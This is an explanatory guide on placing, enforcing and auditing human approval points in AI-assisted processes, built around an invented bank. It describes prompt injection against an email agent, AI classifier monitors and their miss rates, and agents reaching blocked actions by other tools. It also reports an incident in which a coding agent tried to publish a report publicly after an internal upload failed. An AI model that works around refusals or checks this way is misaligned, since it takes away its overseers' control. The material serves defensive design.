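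The tool became a national controversy in 2022, when the Associated Press (AP) reported that it might be racially biased. Oregon stopped using a similar tool that year. In January 2023, the AP reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether Allegheny's tool discriminated against people with disabilities. The county defended the tool and was still using it at the time.

### Who is responsible when a draft is wrong

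People who take part in the design also need to know what they will be responsible for afterwards. In a case study in IMDA's framework, the professional services firm PwC Singapore describes how it divides responsibility for a system of three AI agents that drafts sections of internal reports:

- The **use case owner** confirms that the system suits its purpose, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight.
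- The **technology risk team** helps assess the risks and advises on controls such as access rights.
- The **AI Factory**, the in-house team that built the system, maintains it and manages updates.
- The **end users**, who are specialists in the subject, check, refine and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

This is clearer than most such arrangements, although PwC gives no results. But if a specialist approves a draft with a false figure in it, it is still unclear whether she is accountable or the use case owner is, since the owner had to ensure that oversight worked.

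A responsibility matrix forces an organisation to answer. The usual kind is called RACI, after the four roles it assigns for each task. The *responsible* person does the work, and the *accountable* person answers for the result. People who are *consulted* give advice, and those who are *informed* hear about it. Each task should have exactly one accountable person. PwC doesn't publish a matrix, but part of one might look like this:

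| Task | Use case owner | Technology risk team | AI Factory | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use the system | A and R | C | C | C |
| Update the model | A | C | R | I |
| Approve a draft | A | – | – | R |

In the last row, the owner answers for approvals. PwC could also give the specialist both letters, but then it should make sure she has enough time and can refuse a draft.

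A matrix like this is hard to convert into lanes, because lanes mostly show who is responsible for doing a task. The use case owner and the risk team don't work on individual reports, so they wouldn't appear in a diagram of how staff write one. The agents would have a lane, but they can't be accountable for anything. The matrix also doesn't show when things happen. A "C" for the legal team could mean advice before a decision or a complaint about it afterwards, whereas a BPMN diagram has to place the consultation at a specific point in the process.

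Timeouts cause a similar problem at the bank. The matrix might make one investigator responsible for "Decide on applicant", but an overdue case moves to her colleague and then needs the manager's attention. The bank could make the process owner accountable for every case in the queue, regardless of who is handling it.

Like the EDPS, some respondents to the Dutch draft worried that individual reviewers would be blamed for wider failures. One of them said that larger organisations should name a senior person responsible for the whole algorithmic decision-making process, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of the responses, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025).

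### When the law requires the bank to ask

Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before subjecting workers to a high-risk AI system. It doesn't require employers to consult them, although national law may. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one isn't in force yet.

The bank's credit scoring assesses customers, so Article 26(7) probably doesn't cover it. But Annex III also includes systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour or evaluate workers' performance. If the bank assigned cases by learning to defer, sending each investigator the kinds she had judged best in the past, it could well have to inform the investigators.

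Germany gives employees considerably more power. Under its Works Constitution Act, an employer must tell the works council, elected by employees, about plans to use AI in workflows and discuss the effects early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plan. The employer also needs the council's agreement to use technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

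This right has limits. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. A bank that measures investigators' override rates, review times and catch rates can see what they do. A German works council could insist that the bank report these figures only for the team, though with only two investigators, this would do little to hide individual results. Concern about such monitoring is reasonable, because the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm.

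Customers' right to be heard is weaker. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment when its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires it to seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate", subject to commercial interests and security. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities say that it should record its reasons if it doesn't ask, or if it decides against the views it receives. The Dutch draft adds the assessors' perspective. In a separate draft on explaining automated decisions, the Dutch authority mentions asking individuals for their opinion before the assessment is final, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*.

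### Is participation late or symbolic?

Critics say organisations often consult people after making the important choices, then use the consultation to defend those choices. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues (2023) examined published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that participants usually gave input but seldom had power over the main decisions.

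The two cases support the criticism to different degrees. At Allegheny, the studies of what workers wanted appeared about six years after the launch. The county had met with community groups and commissioned an ethical review while developing the tool, but this earlier consultation evidently didn't settle whether the score measured what screeners needed to know. At Duke, clinicians influenced the purpose, the recipient of the alert and the threshold before the launch, and nurses changed the workflow after it, so their participation was neither late nor symbolic. But the hospital needed these professionals' cooperation, and patients had no comparable influence.

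The usual excuse for asking the people affected late is the staff time it takes. Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 staff hours. In the last four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between the different roles, less than 1% of the total. Design meetings and training took many more hours, but asking people earlier wouldn't necessarily have added to them.

An organisation can test its own consultation by listing every request, who made it, what changed in the diagram and, if nothing did, why. If managers get arrows moved while customers only get friendlier wording, the list would support the critics. It should also record when people first saw a draft and whether they could still object to using AI at all.

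### Five changes to the bank's diagram

Suppose the bank shows its fraud review to each group before the programmers start. These are invented requests, but each would change what the software does:

| Who asks | Problem they notice | Change in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud investigators | When a case times out, the second investigator starts again from nothing | A data object, "Notes so far", goes to the second user task |
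| Process owner | The manager may find nobody to take an overdue case | The escalation leads to a user task for a trained deputy |
| Legal and risk staff | A carelessly worded request for a document could tip off a suspect | "Ask" sends a fixed text, with no free-text field |
| Engineers | The agent's assessment is out of date once a missing document arrives | The new document goes to "Score application" before the investigator sees the case again |
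| Customers | An innocent explanation never reaches the investigator | A message from the customer's pool adds an explanation to the file |

The engineers' request could accidentally remove a human decision. If the agent gives the applicant a lower score the second time, the decision table will send the case straight to "Activate account", even though the investigator had doubts and hasn't decided yet. The table therefore needs another column, "Already under review?", and a rule that sends every case already under review back to her. Because only one rule may match, the designer also has to put "No" in that column for the four existing rules.

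The customers' request might come from students in a hall of residence who share a phone number, and the agent treats a shared number as a sign of fraud. The bank could invite them to explain, but a message sent only to flagged applicants would reveal that the bank suspects them. Once legal staff have approved the wording, it could instead send the same neutral message to all 100 people whose files the investigators review, including the 50 in the random sample. If half of them reply and each reply takes five minutes to read, the investigators need about four extra hours, on top of the 50 hours those files already take. Some fraudsters will invent a good explanation, so the investigator should check it against the documents before she grants access.

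## Approval points for AI agents that choose their own steps

The bank's diagrams so far assume that someone knows the order of the steps before a case arrives, but with an AI agent that may not be true. The bank's email agent might start by opening an attachment, searching the customer records, or writing back to ask for a missing page. If it has five possible actions and uses each once, there are 120 possible orders, and it can also skip or repeat actions. A designer can't place an approval after step 3 if step 3 differs from one email to the next.

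The designer can still list the actions, because an agent affects other systems only through its tools. A tool is ordinary software that runs at the agent's request, such as "search customer records" or "change phone number". The designer can therefore attach the approval to a kind of action instead of a place in a sequence. For example, a clerk has to approve a phone number change whenever the agent attempts one. Singapore's triggers for approval, such as irreversibility, suit this approach because they also describe actions.

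Rules of this kind usually apply to one action at a time, so they can allow harmful combinations. Reading a customer's file and sending an email may each be harmless, but together they can leak the file. The bank can reduce this risk by restricting the details of an action as well as its type, for example by letting the agent send only fixed templates.

### One approval from start to finish

Suppose an email asks for a second account and adds that the customer has a new phone number. The bank sends security codes by phone, so a wrong change could give a thief access to the first account. The approval then works like this:

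1. The agent proposes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the details, here the customer's number and the new phone number. Nothing has changed yet, because the model can't run the tool itself.
2. The software around the model checks the call against a rule. The rule returns "allow", "ask" or "deny".
3. Because the rule for phone numbers returns "ask", the software pauses the run and saves its state, including the proposed call.
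4. A clerk sees the request and approves, edits or rejects it.
5. The run resumes. The software carries out the approved or edited call, or tells the agent that the clerk refused, and the agent continues from there.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, documents this cycle. A person can approve a call, edit it before it runs, reject it with feedback, or respond directly. The last option is for tools that ask a person something, and LangChain warns developers not to use it for refusals, because the software treats a response as the result of a successful tool call. If the clerk typed "No, this looks like fraud" as a response, the phone number would stay the same, but the agent might tell the customer that it had changed.

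OpenAI offers a similar toolkit, described in *Human-in-the-loop*. It pauses the run, returns the calls that need approval and later resumes from the saved state. If the agent passes part of its work to a second agent, the second agent's approval requests still appear in the original run, so delegating a task doesn't avoid the approval.

One of OpenAI's code examples saves the paused run to a file that a different program can load later. The clerk can therefore leave a decision from Friday until Monday. By then the customer may have withdrawn, so the tool should check the facts again before it acts.

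### Why an instruction to the agent isn't enough

A much simpler method is to write "never change a phone number without asking the clerk" in the agent's instructions. The agent will probably follow this most of the time, but it can misread an instruction. A fraudster can also hide text in an email telling the agent that the clerk has already agreed, an attack known as prompt injection. For higher-risk actions, IMDA therefore recommends fixed system-level rules, such as access controls on the tool itself.

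In an order-cancellation example from OpenAI, the agent's instructions tell it to use the cancellation tool, while the approval requirement is a setting in the tool's code. The agent can decide that a customer's order needs cancelling, but the run then pauses for approval, regardless of what the agent has read or concluded.

The approval channel can fail too. The clerk's screen may crash, or the agent may be running overnight with nobody to ask. The software should then refuse the action. If it treated a timeout as approval, an attacker could get an action through by overloading the channel. Gradion AI, a small open-source framework, treats a request as rejected if the program handling it stops listening or a time limit passes. IMDA recommends the same default when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no policy covers.

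After a refusal, an agent may still pursue its goal another way. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes an incident of its own in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check blocked it. If the clerk can't be reached about a phone number, the bank must also make sure that no other tool can change the number.

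### CodeBuddy's permission levels

The Chinese technology company Tencent has built these ideas into CodeBuddy, an agent that writes, tests and deploys software. In a case study for IMDA, it describes default permissions that depend on the action:

| Action | Does a person have to approve it? | How long the approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No | – |
| Change files | Yes | Until the session ends |
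| Run a command on the computer | Yes | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the internet | Yes | Not specified |
| Use an outside tool | Depends on allow, ask and deny rules | Set by the rules, with an extra check when a new tool server first connects |

Users and organisations can loosen these defaults for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to passwords. CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. This helps developers who can't read the commands, but they have to trust the explanations.

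Approvals for commands last longest, which is odd because a command can do almost anything on the computer. Tencent's CodeBuddy addresses this by asking for approval again when a later command looks suspicious, even if it resembles one the developer has approved permanently. It also splits combined commands. According to CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*, each part needs permission, so a standing permission for one command doesn't cover a second one attached to it.

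The order in which the software checks its rules can determine whether anyone sees a request. CodeBuddy checks deny rules first, then the allow rules of trusted users, and only later the ask rules. A developer's own allow rule can therefore bypass an approval that the rest of the team wanted, but it can't override a deny rule. A bank using such a system for phone numbers should prevent individual clerks from adding allow rules.

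When CodeBuddy can't show an approval dialog, it denies any action that needs approval. It is less strict about checks that a team writes itself. Such a check can block an action by returning a particular error code, but if it fails with most other codes, CodeBuddy shows the error and doesn't block the action. A bank that relied on such a check could lose its protection through a programming mistake.

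A rule for one tool may also leave the agent another way to take the same action. According to CodeBuddy's documentation, for example, a rule against editing certain files doesn't stop the agent from running a small program that edits them. To prevent this, the organisation needs a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system limits which files and networks a program can reach.

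### How often people approve, and how often they should have refused

Tencent's case study includes no figures on how well developers use these approvals. Most of the published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% it reported earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most requests are for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

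To find out whether people notice harmful commands when an AI agent asks for approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 requests.

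With the same costs as before, these rates would raise the bank's routing threshold from 1.4% at the assumed catch rate of 70% to about 7.4% at a catch rate of 13.6%, and to 20% at a catch rate of 5%. It is therefore hardly worth asking a clerk who has just clicked through 50 harmless requests to check the next one, unless that request is very likely to be wrong or would do far more damage.

The clerk may well do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, since she might have to explain a stolen account. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the trial when it was replacing these requests with an automated check. The decline over a session is weaker evidence than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the figures compare different people. But even if the clerk caught three times the average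 tester's share of dangerous requests, she would miss more than half of them.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops.

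Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions don't measure caught errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Monitoring also works better for software, which people can test before release, than for a phone number that a thief can use within minutes.

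Based on the same research, Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from such a policy. Its trial supports the argument for routine requests, but doesn't support dropping approvals for rare, serious actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, though the estimate is rough because Claude itself classified the calls. If the email agent's actions were similar, asking only about the irreversible ones would mean eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for the clerk to read each one.

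### Plans, batches and limits on access

Having a person **approve a plan** before the agent starts can reduce the number of requests. In *Handle approvals and user input*, documentation from the data software company Snowflake, the agent submits its plan as text. If the person rejects it, the agent stays in planning mode and can revise the plan using the person's comments. Once the person approves the plan, planning mode ends and the usual permission rules apply to later actions.

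People seem to take plans more seriously than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual requests. A plan is easier to judge because it shows what the actions are for. The higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people catch more dangerous actions, though, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. An agent can depart from an approved plan, so the clerk's agreement to "update the customer's record" shouldn't count as permission to enter a particular new phone number.

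**Batching** shows the person several requests at once. When an agent proposes several calls that need approval, LangChain bundles them into a single interruption and runs the other calls immediately. The clerk is interrupted less often but has just as many decisions to make, and an "approve all" button would make it easy to skip most of them. In LangChain's default mode, the decisions must also come back in the same order as the requests, so a screen that sorts requests by customer name could attach the clerk's approval to the wrong call.

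**Limits on access** avoid approval requests by making some harmful actions impossible. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, describes an example in IMDA's framework. Before its payroll agent starts each month, the human resources director issues an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks anything outside those limits. The director makes one decision before the run instead of one per payment. The agent can still make errors within the limits, such as overpaying one employee while the total stays under the maximum.

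Such limits can reduce an agent's requests for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in use inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox without asking anyone. The other 720 went beyond its limits and would each have needed a person's approval.

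### Letting another AI screen the requests

OpenAI passed those 720 requests to a separate AI agent, which approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused.

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code uses a similar check. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without screening, but riskier actions go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block them. The classifier first runs a quick check that leans toward blocking, then reasons about any action that check flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to allow something harmful. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session,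 a person takes over, or the software ends the run if there is no one to ask.

The companies tested their systems on different cases, so the table can't show which system is better:

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ordinary actions by its employees' agents | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Anthropic: real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Anthropic: artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
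| Anthropic: the dangerous commands from the trial with testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| OpenAI: artificial actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Not stated | 9.7% missed |
| OpenAI: artificial prompt injections of three kinds | Not stated | 0.7% missed |

The 17% miss rate matters most because it comes from real mistakes, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's, partly because the classifier doesn't check some file edits.

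Auto mode did far better than the testers on identical commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

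For an agent that reads strangers' emails, resistance to prompt injection matters most. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves.

Automated screening isn't a human decision point, since most actions go ahead without a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues say that attackers can mislead the reviewing agent, and that it never sees what the main agent does inside the sandbox. At the bank, screening could replace the clerk's approval for routine actions, giving her time to examine phone number changes properly.

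### A BPMN extension for agents

The BPMN extension by Ait and colleagues marks an agent's lane and its reliability. They also want diagrams to show how agents work together. In their example, one agent checks whether a software bug report is valid, two others write competing fixes, the first agent chooses one, and a human maintainer reviews the result.

In the extension, each agent's lane shows a role and a trust score. The role is "manager" or "worker", and a manager can choose among the workers' outputs. The trust score runs from 0 to 100 and indicates how reliable the agent is. A task can also have its own score, which can determine where a case goes next.

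A letter on a task shows who gives feedback on the agent's first answer, a process the paper calls reflection. The feedback can come from the agent itself (self-reflection), another agent (cross-reflection) or a person (human-reflection). Human-reflection is a human decision point only if the case waits for the person's review.

Where the work splits between several agents, a marked gateway shows how they collaborate. A second gateway shows how the process merges their outputs:

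| How the agents work | How the process settles on one output |
|---|---|
| They vote on independent proposals | By majority, absolute majority or minority |
| Each has a role | A manager chooses, or the process combines the specialists' parts |
| They debate, adjusting their answers after feedback | By a vote or by role |
| They compete | The fastest or the most complete output wins |

An ordinary BPMN gateway only routes a case, but an AI agent may be making a decision at one of these merging gateways. An auditor who learned to ignore gateway diamonds when looking for decisions would miss it. The paper suggests that the trust score could come from the underlying model or the agent's setup, but gives no method for calculating it. A single score would also hide differences between tasks, since an agent could read typed forms well and handwritten ones badly.

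Ait and colleagues have built an open-source editor for drawing these diagrams. When they published the notation, they had not yet written the planned software for turning a diagram into a running process. The extension is a proposal for describing agents more precisely, but they had not tested it with users, so there is no evidence yet that readers understand the diagrams better.

### The ad-hoc sub-process

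Standard BPMN already has a symbol for work without a fixed order, the ad-hoc sub-process. It is a box with a wavy line (~) at the bottom, and the tasks inside need no arrows between them. Whoever performs the work decides which tasks to do, in which order and how often. The designer specifies when the work in the box is finished (the completion condition) and whether several tasks may run at once.

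The symbol is older than today's AI agents, but it suits them well. If an agent chooses the tasks, each automated task in the box can represent one of its tools, so the box shows everything the agent can do. The symbol resembles CMMN's discretionary tasks, but the bank can keep it in the same diagram as the rest of onboarding.

The designer can still draw arrows between some of the tasks. An arrow from a user task called "Approve change" to a service task called "Change phone number" means that the change can't start until the clerk has approved it. Nobody knows in advance when these two tasks will happen, or whether they will, but the approval always comes immediately before the change.

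Researchers have begun to use the term "agentic business process management" for running processes in which AI agents choose some of the steps. The process owner's work shifts from prescribing the order of steps towards deciding the agent's goal, its tools and which actions need a person. An ad-hoc sub-process can record most of these choices.

### The bank's email agent, drawn both ways

With **the extension by Ait and colleagues**, the bank draws a lane for the email agent and marks it as a worker with a trust score of 92. The score is based on a made-up pilot result, in which the agent read 92% of forms correctly. Its task "Extract data" is marked with the letter for cross-reflection because a second agent compares the extracted fields with the form. An ordinary gateway then sends unreadable forms to a user task in the clerk's lane. For the other forms, the customer confirms the details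 and a service task registers the request.

This diagram shows how the agents produce and check the data, but its steps have a fixed order, so it suits an agent that has freedom only within a task. If every email contains the same form, this is all the bank needs, and the diagram would still be correct without the special symbols.

**The ad-hoc version** suits an inbox where one email contains a form, the next asks a question and a third mentions a new phone number. The bank draws one box called "Handle email". The completion condition is that the agent has registered the request, answered the question or handed the email to the clerk, with no approval still pending. A table of rules accompanies the box:

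| Action | Rule | How it appears in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email and its attachments | Allow | Service task without arrows |
| Search customer records | Allow | Service task without arrows |
| Send the sender a fixed template | Allow | Service task without arrows |
| Register a request | Allow once the customer has confirmed the details | Arrow from "Receive confirmation" |
| Change a phone number | Ask the clerk | Arrow from "Approve change" |
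| Send free text or delete an email | Deny | Not in the box |
| Anything else | Deny | Not in the box |

The clerk should see the original email, the old and new numbers and the customer's record, and she should phone the *old* number before she decides. She can approve the change, correct a misread digit or reject the request. If she doesn't answer within two working days, the old number stays in place and the request passes to a colleague.

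The diagram offers no protection unless the software enforces it. Before launch, the bank should send the agent an email containing a hidden instruction to change a customer's number, then check that the request reaches the clerk. It should repeat the test with the clerk's screen disconnected, and again with a second agent doing part of the work. The number should stay the same in every test.

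## Recording and auditing human decisions

Tests before launch can show the bank that its software waits for a person, but people will later have other questions. A refused customer may ask who decided her case and on what grounds, and an auditor may ask why investigators open only 100 of every 1,000 files. The bank needs a separate record for each kind of question. A *decision record* shows what happened in each case, and a *design record* explains why each human decision point is where it is.

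### The design record

An invented entry for the bank's fraud review might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision point | "Decide on applicant", before "Activate account" |
| Versions | Diagram 4 and decision table 3, both in force from 1 March |
| Reason | A wrong flag can deny an honest person an account, and an investigator with the full file can often spot the mistake |
| Rejected alternatives | Reviewing all 1,000 files a month (500 hours of work, 300 available); activating the account after two days without an answer |
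| Agreed by | Process owner, legal department, both fraud investigators |
| Objections | One investigator wanted a routing threshold of 50 instead of 60. The process owner refused because the queue was already long |
| Reopen if | The agent's model changes, or the monthly samples turn up two missed fraudsters in a year |

Teams tend to leave rejected alternatives out of their decision records, although a new manager will need them. If they are recorded and she proposes activating accounts automatically after two days, she can see that the bank already rejected this and why. She can also see when a reason no longer holds, for example because the bank has hired three more investigators.

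An auditor checking an old case needs the version dates to know which threshold applied. Suppose the threshold was 55 until the end of February, before rising to its current level. An applicant who scored 57 in February needed a review, but an auditor using the current table would conclude that she didn't.

Jalali's six checkpoints would produce much of this record, because at each one the team writes down why it adopts, adapts, postpones or rejects an AI component. At the implementation checkpoint, it also notes any remaining risks. The record then needs updating. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, recommends re-evaluating the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, because a change in its logic can make reviewers' training obsolete.

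### Impact assessments and technical documentation

EU law requires up to three documents that overlap with the design record.

Under the GDPR, a **data protection impact assessment** must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures against them. In its consultation draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says the organisation should also record how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage, and suggests including the results of trial runs with reviewers. In earlier advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) insisted that compliance with Article 22 be an integral part of the assessment. The bank should therefore state that an investigator decides on flagged applicants before activation and that software alone decides on most of the others, and name the exception that permits the software to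 do so.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a **fundamental rights impact assessment** before first use. These deployers include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and how the system could harm them. It also describes its human oversight measures and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must report the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when any of these elements changes. Where a data protection impact assessment already covers a point, the deployer can build on that assessment.

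The provider is responsible for the **technical documentation** described in Annex IV. It covers the main design choices and the reasons for them, the trade-offs, and the tests, with reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also include an assessment of which human oversight measures the system needs and what would help deployers interpret the system's output. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, confirms the duty to keep it.

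The bank would need an Article 27 assessment for a credit-scoring system it deploys, but probably not for its fraud agent, which falls outside the high-risk category. None of the three documents expressly requires a deployer to list the decision points it considered and rejected, although assessing necessity comes close. The organisation can complete all three before any customer applies, so they are evidence of what it planned.

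### A record for each case

The decision record has to let someone who wasn't there reconstruct a decision. This invented entry concerns one of the students who share a phone number:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Application 2311 |
| Versions | Screening agent 3.2, decision table 3, diagram 4 |
| Why a person decided | Fraud score of 71, above the threshold of 60 |
| Output shown | "Phone number appears in three other applications", with the guidebook passage on linked accounts |
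| Times | File opened 13:38; own view recorded 14:01; agent's assessment shown 14:02; decision 14:10 |
| Person and role | Investigator 1, fraud investigator |
| Own view | "Documents look genuine. Probably honest." |
| Action | Granted full access, overriding the flag |
| Reason | "All four live in the same hall of residence. The tenancy agreement, page 2, gives the hall's phone number." |

The bank has to save the agent's output as the investigator saw it. Running the agent again next year may produce a different assessment, especially after an update, and an auditor would then judge her on evidence she never saw.

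A reason is useful if someone else can check it. Anyone can check a reason that cites page 2 of the tenancy agreement, but "reviewed, no concerns" could be written on any of the bank's files. Because the investigator recorded her own view before seeing the agent's assessment, the entry also shows how the assessment affected her. If she changes her mind in nearly every case where the agent disagrees, the bank should find out why.

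The record should include cases in which nobody answered, because a timeout moves the case without anyone deciding. When an agent proposes an action, it should include the proposed call, any changes the clerk made and the call that finally ran, as well as refused and blocked actions. A log is weak evidence against an administrator who can edit it. According to IMDA, the log of Terminal 3's payroll agent includes blocked actions and is tamper-proof, so that investigators can rely on it after an incident.

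### What logs the AI Act requires

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when the system becomes risky or changes substantially, and let the provider and the deployer monitor how it works. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't expressly require the log to identify the reviewer.

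Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. The deployer's duties aren't in force yet, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

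These duties can leave the human decision unrecorded. The AI system's log may end when the system returns a score. The investigator then decides in the onboarding software, which may come from a different company. The bank has to link the records from the two systems, and the simplest way is to use the same case number in both.

Six months is also short for this purpose. A fraudster may leave an account unused for a year before emptying it, and EU money-laundering rules generally require banks to keep customer records for five years after the relationship ends. But the bank can't keep everything forever, because the entries contain personal data about customers and investigators.

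### Comparing the log with the diagram

An event log records which step happened in which case, when, and who performed it. Conformance checking compares it with the process diagram to find where practice departed from the design. Here is part of the bank's invented log for two applicants:

| Case | Time | Event | Performed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2311 | 09:00 | Score application: 71 | Screening agent |
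| 2311 | 09:01 | Determine route: investigator | Software |
| 2311 | 14:10 | Decide on applicant: grant | Investigator 1 |
| 2311 | 14:11 | Activate account | Software |
| 2312 | 09:02 | Score application: 66 | Screening agent |
| 2312 | 09:03 | Determine route: investigator | Software |
| 2312 | 11:40 | Activate account | Customer relations officer |

An analyst can check ten months of such entries as follows:

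1. **Sort the events** by case and then by time.
2. **Find the cases that needed a review.** She recalculates this from each score and the list of random samples, using the decision table in force that day. This gives 1,000 cases. If she relied on the recorded route instead, she would miss any case that the software had misrouted.
3. **Close the path that doesn't apply.** The diagram has a direct arrow to "Activate account" for low scores outside the sample. If she leaves it open, case 2312 will look normal, because its order of steps is one that the diagram allows.
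4. **Replay each case** by moving a token through the diagram, one logged event at a time. In case 2312, the log reaches "Activate account" while the token is still waiting for an investigator.
5. **Count the cases** that don't fit and find out what happened in each.

She finds that 940 cases passed through the review before anything else happened, and 60 reached activation without it. The bank should report this as 94%. Process mining software may instead report an average over all the steps, usually called fitness. A common formula is

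½(1 − *m*/*c*) + ½(1 − *r*/*p*),

where *p* is the number of tokens the replay produces, *c* the number it uses up, *m* the number that were missing when a step needed one, and *r* the number left over at the end. Suppose every complete case has the four steps of case 2311. It produces and uses five tokens, one at the start and one for each step. A case that skips the review produces and uses four, with one missing and one left over. Altogether, that makes 4,940 tokens produced and used, 60 missing and 60 left over, so the fitness is 98.8%. A manager who sees only this figure is unlikely to guess that 6% of the required reviews didn't happen.

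The analyst then looks into the 60 cases:

| Cases | What happened | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | After a software update, the second timer activated the account instead of alerting the manager | Correct the timer and review the 31 customers |
| 17 | Staff opened accounts through an old administrator screen after customers complained | Close the screen and deal with the queue |
| 8 | An investigator decided, but after activation | Find out what let activation start early |
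| 4 | An investigator decided in time, on paper, during a power cut | Add the paper decisions to the log |

In the last four cases, a person made a decision, but the log doesn't record it. A missing event is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof that nobody reviewed the case.

Each of the 940 entries likewise proves only that someone using an investigator's account completed the task before activation, provided the clocks and the log are reliable. It doesn't prove that the investigator opened the documents, that nobody else used her password, or that her decision was right. The check also provides no information about the 9,000 applicants who didn't need a review under the bank's rule. Because it only measures whether the bank followed that rule, the result could be perfect even if the rule were bad.

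The same method can also find cases where staff bypass the AI part of a process, which Jalali mentions. If investigators rarely open the agent's assessment, they may have found that it wastes their time.

### What the EDPS and Singapore suggest measuring

Checking the quality of the reviews takes other measures. The EDPS wrote its checklist for the EU's own institutions, but its suggestions overlap with IMDA's:

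| Measure | EDPS | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Track it, and record and analyse every override | A low rate may signal rubber-stamping |
| Response time | Measure the average | A short time may signal automation bias or fatigue |
| Agreement between reviewers | Document how often they agree, and have a procedure for disputes | Look for "outliers" whose decisions differ greatly from the norm |
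| Repeat checks | Sample the decision logs, for example 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes | Audit human oversight regularly |
| Planted errors | Introduce them regularly and record accuracy and speed | No specific suggestion |

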